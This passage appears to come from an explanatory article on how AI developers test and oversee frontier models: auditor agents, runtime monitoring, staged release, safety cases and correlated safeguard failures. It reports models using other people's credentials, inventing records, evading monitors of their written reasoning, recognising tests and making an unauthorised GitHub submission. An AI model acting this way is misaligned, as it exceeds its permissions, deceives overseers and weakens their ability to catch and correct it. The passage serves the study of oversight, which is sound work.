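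OpenAI also uses AI agents as auditors. They search for ways to make a model misbehave and adjust the task after each attempt. The auditors have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost ones. This kind of search can find failures too rare to turn up in a random sample. However, its cases are not drawn from real use, so the 3/n limit does not apply. If the auditors find nothing, that is reassuring only if they would probably have found a failure that existed.

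Monitoring checks real use directly, so it doesn't depend on a test resembling real use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system that inspects a model's internal activity as the model produces each small piece of text, and refers suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. The system adds about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covers. At first it covered training, tests and some internal use, but by November 2026 OpenAI was monitoring its leading models in most internal and external settings, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

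A monitor can also miss failures, especially unfamiliar ones if it is a learned system. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning, according to an OpenAI report quoted by thezvi. When OpenAI replayed tasks in which its long-running model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions and missed only minor ones. But OpenAI replayed only a small number of known cases, and it had built the safeguards in response to similar incidents, so the result is closer to a score on training data than to evidence about new failures.

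With staged release, a developer gives a model to a few people first, so that fewer are affected if it fails. OpenAI discovered the long-running model's behaviour during limited internal use, after its existing tests had missed it. The company paused access, built new tests from the incidents and restored access with closer monitoring. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before public release.

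A small first stage can still miss a rare failure. A failure that happens once in a million uses has a 1% chance of appearing in 10,000 uses by employees, but would appear about 1,000 times in a billion uses by the public. Employees also use models differently from the public, as OpenAI acknowledges. Withdrawing a model does not always undo what it did. OpenAI quickly closed the unauthorised GitHub submission, but other researchers had already seen it and used the method in their own work.

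### Safety cases

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents, ideally **safety cases**, before developers continue any large reinforcement learning run on a leading model. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". Anthropic adopted this definition from the UK AI Safety Institute. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that such arguments have historically come from safety-critical industries.

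In a safety case, the developer explains why test results should carry over to a particular use, and others can challenge that explanation. If the use changes, the developer needs a new argument. OpenAI's guidelines also call for developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further work, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use by employees or customers.

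OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new and complex behaviour. Anthropic thinks a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible, and hopes instead for arguments that the probability of catastrophe is below some limit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

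A safety case that relies on several safeguards also needs evidence about whether they fail together. Suppose a model's training, its sandbox and its monitor each fail to stop 1% of dangerous actions. If their failures are independent, one dangerous action in a million gets past all three, but if the same unfamiliar situations defeat all three, one in a hundred does. Testing each safeguard separately cannot distinguish these possibilities, so the developer has to test them together. Supporting the figure of one in a million would take about 3 million attempted dangerous actions, with none getting past all three safeguards.
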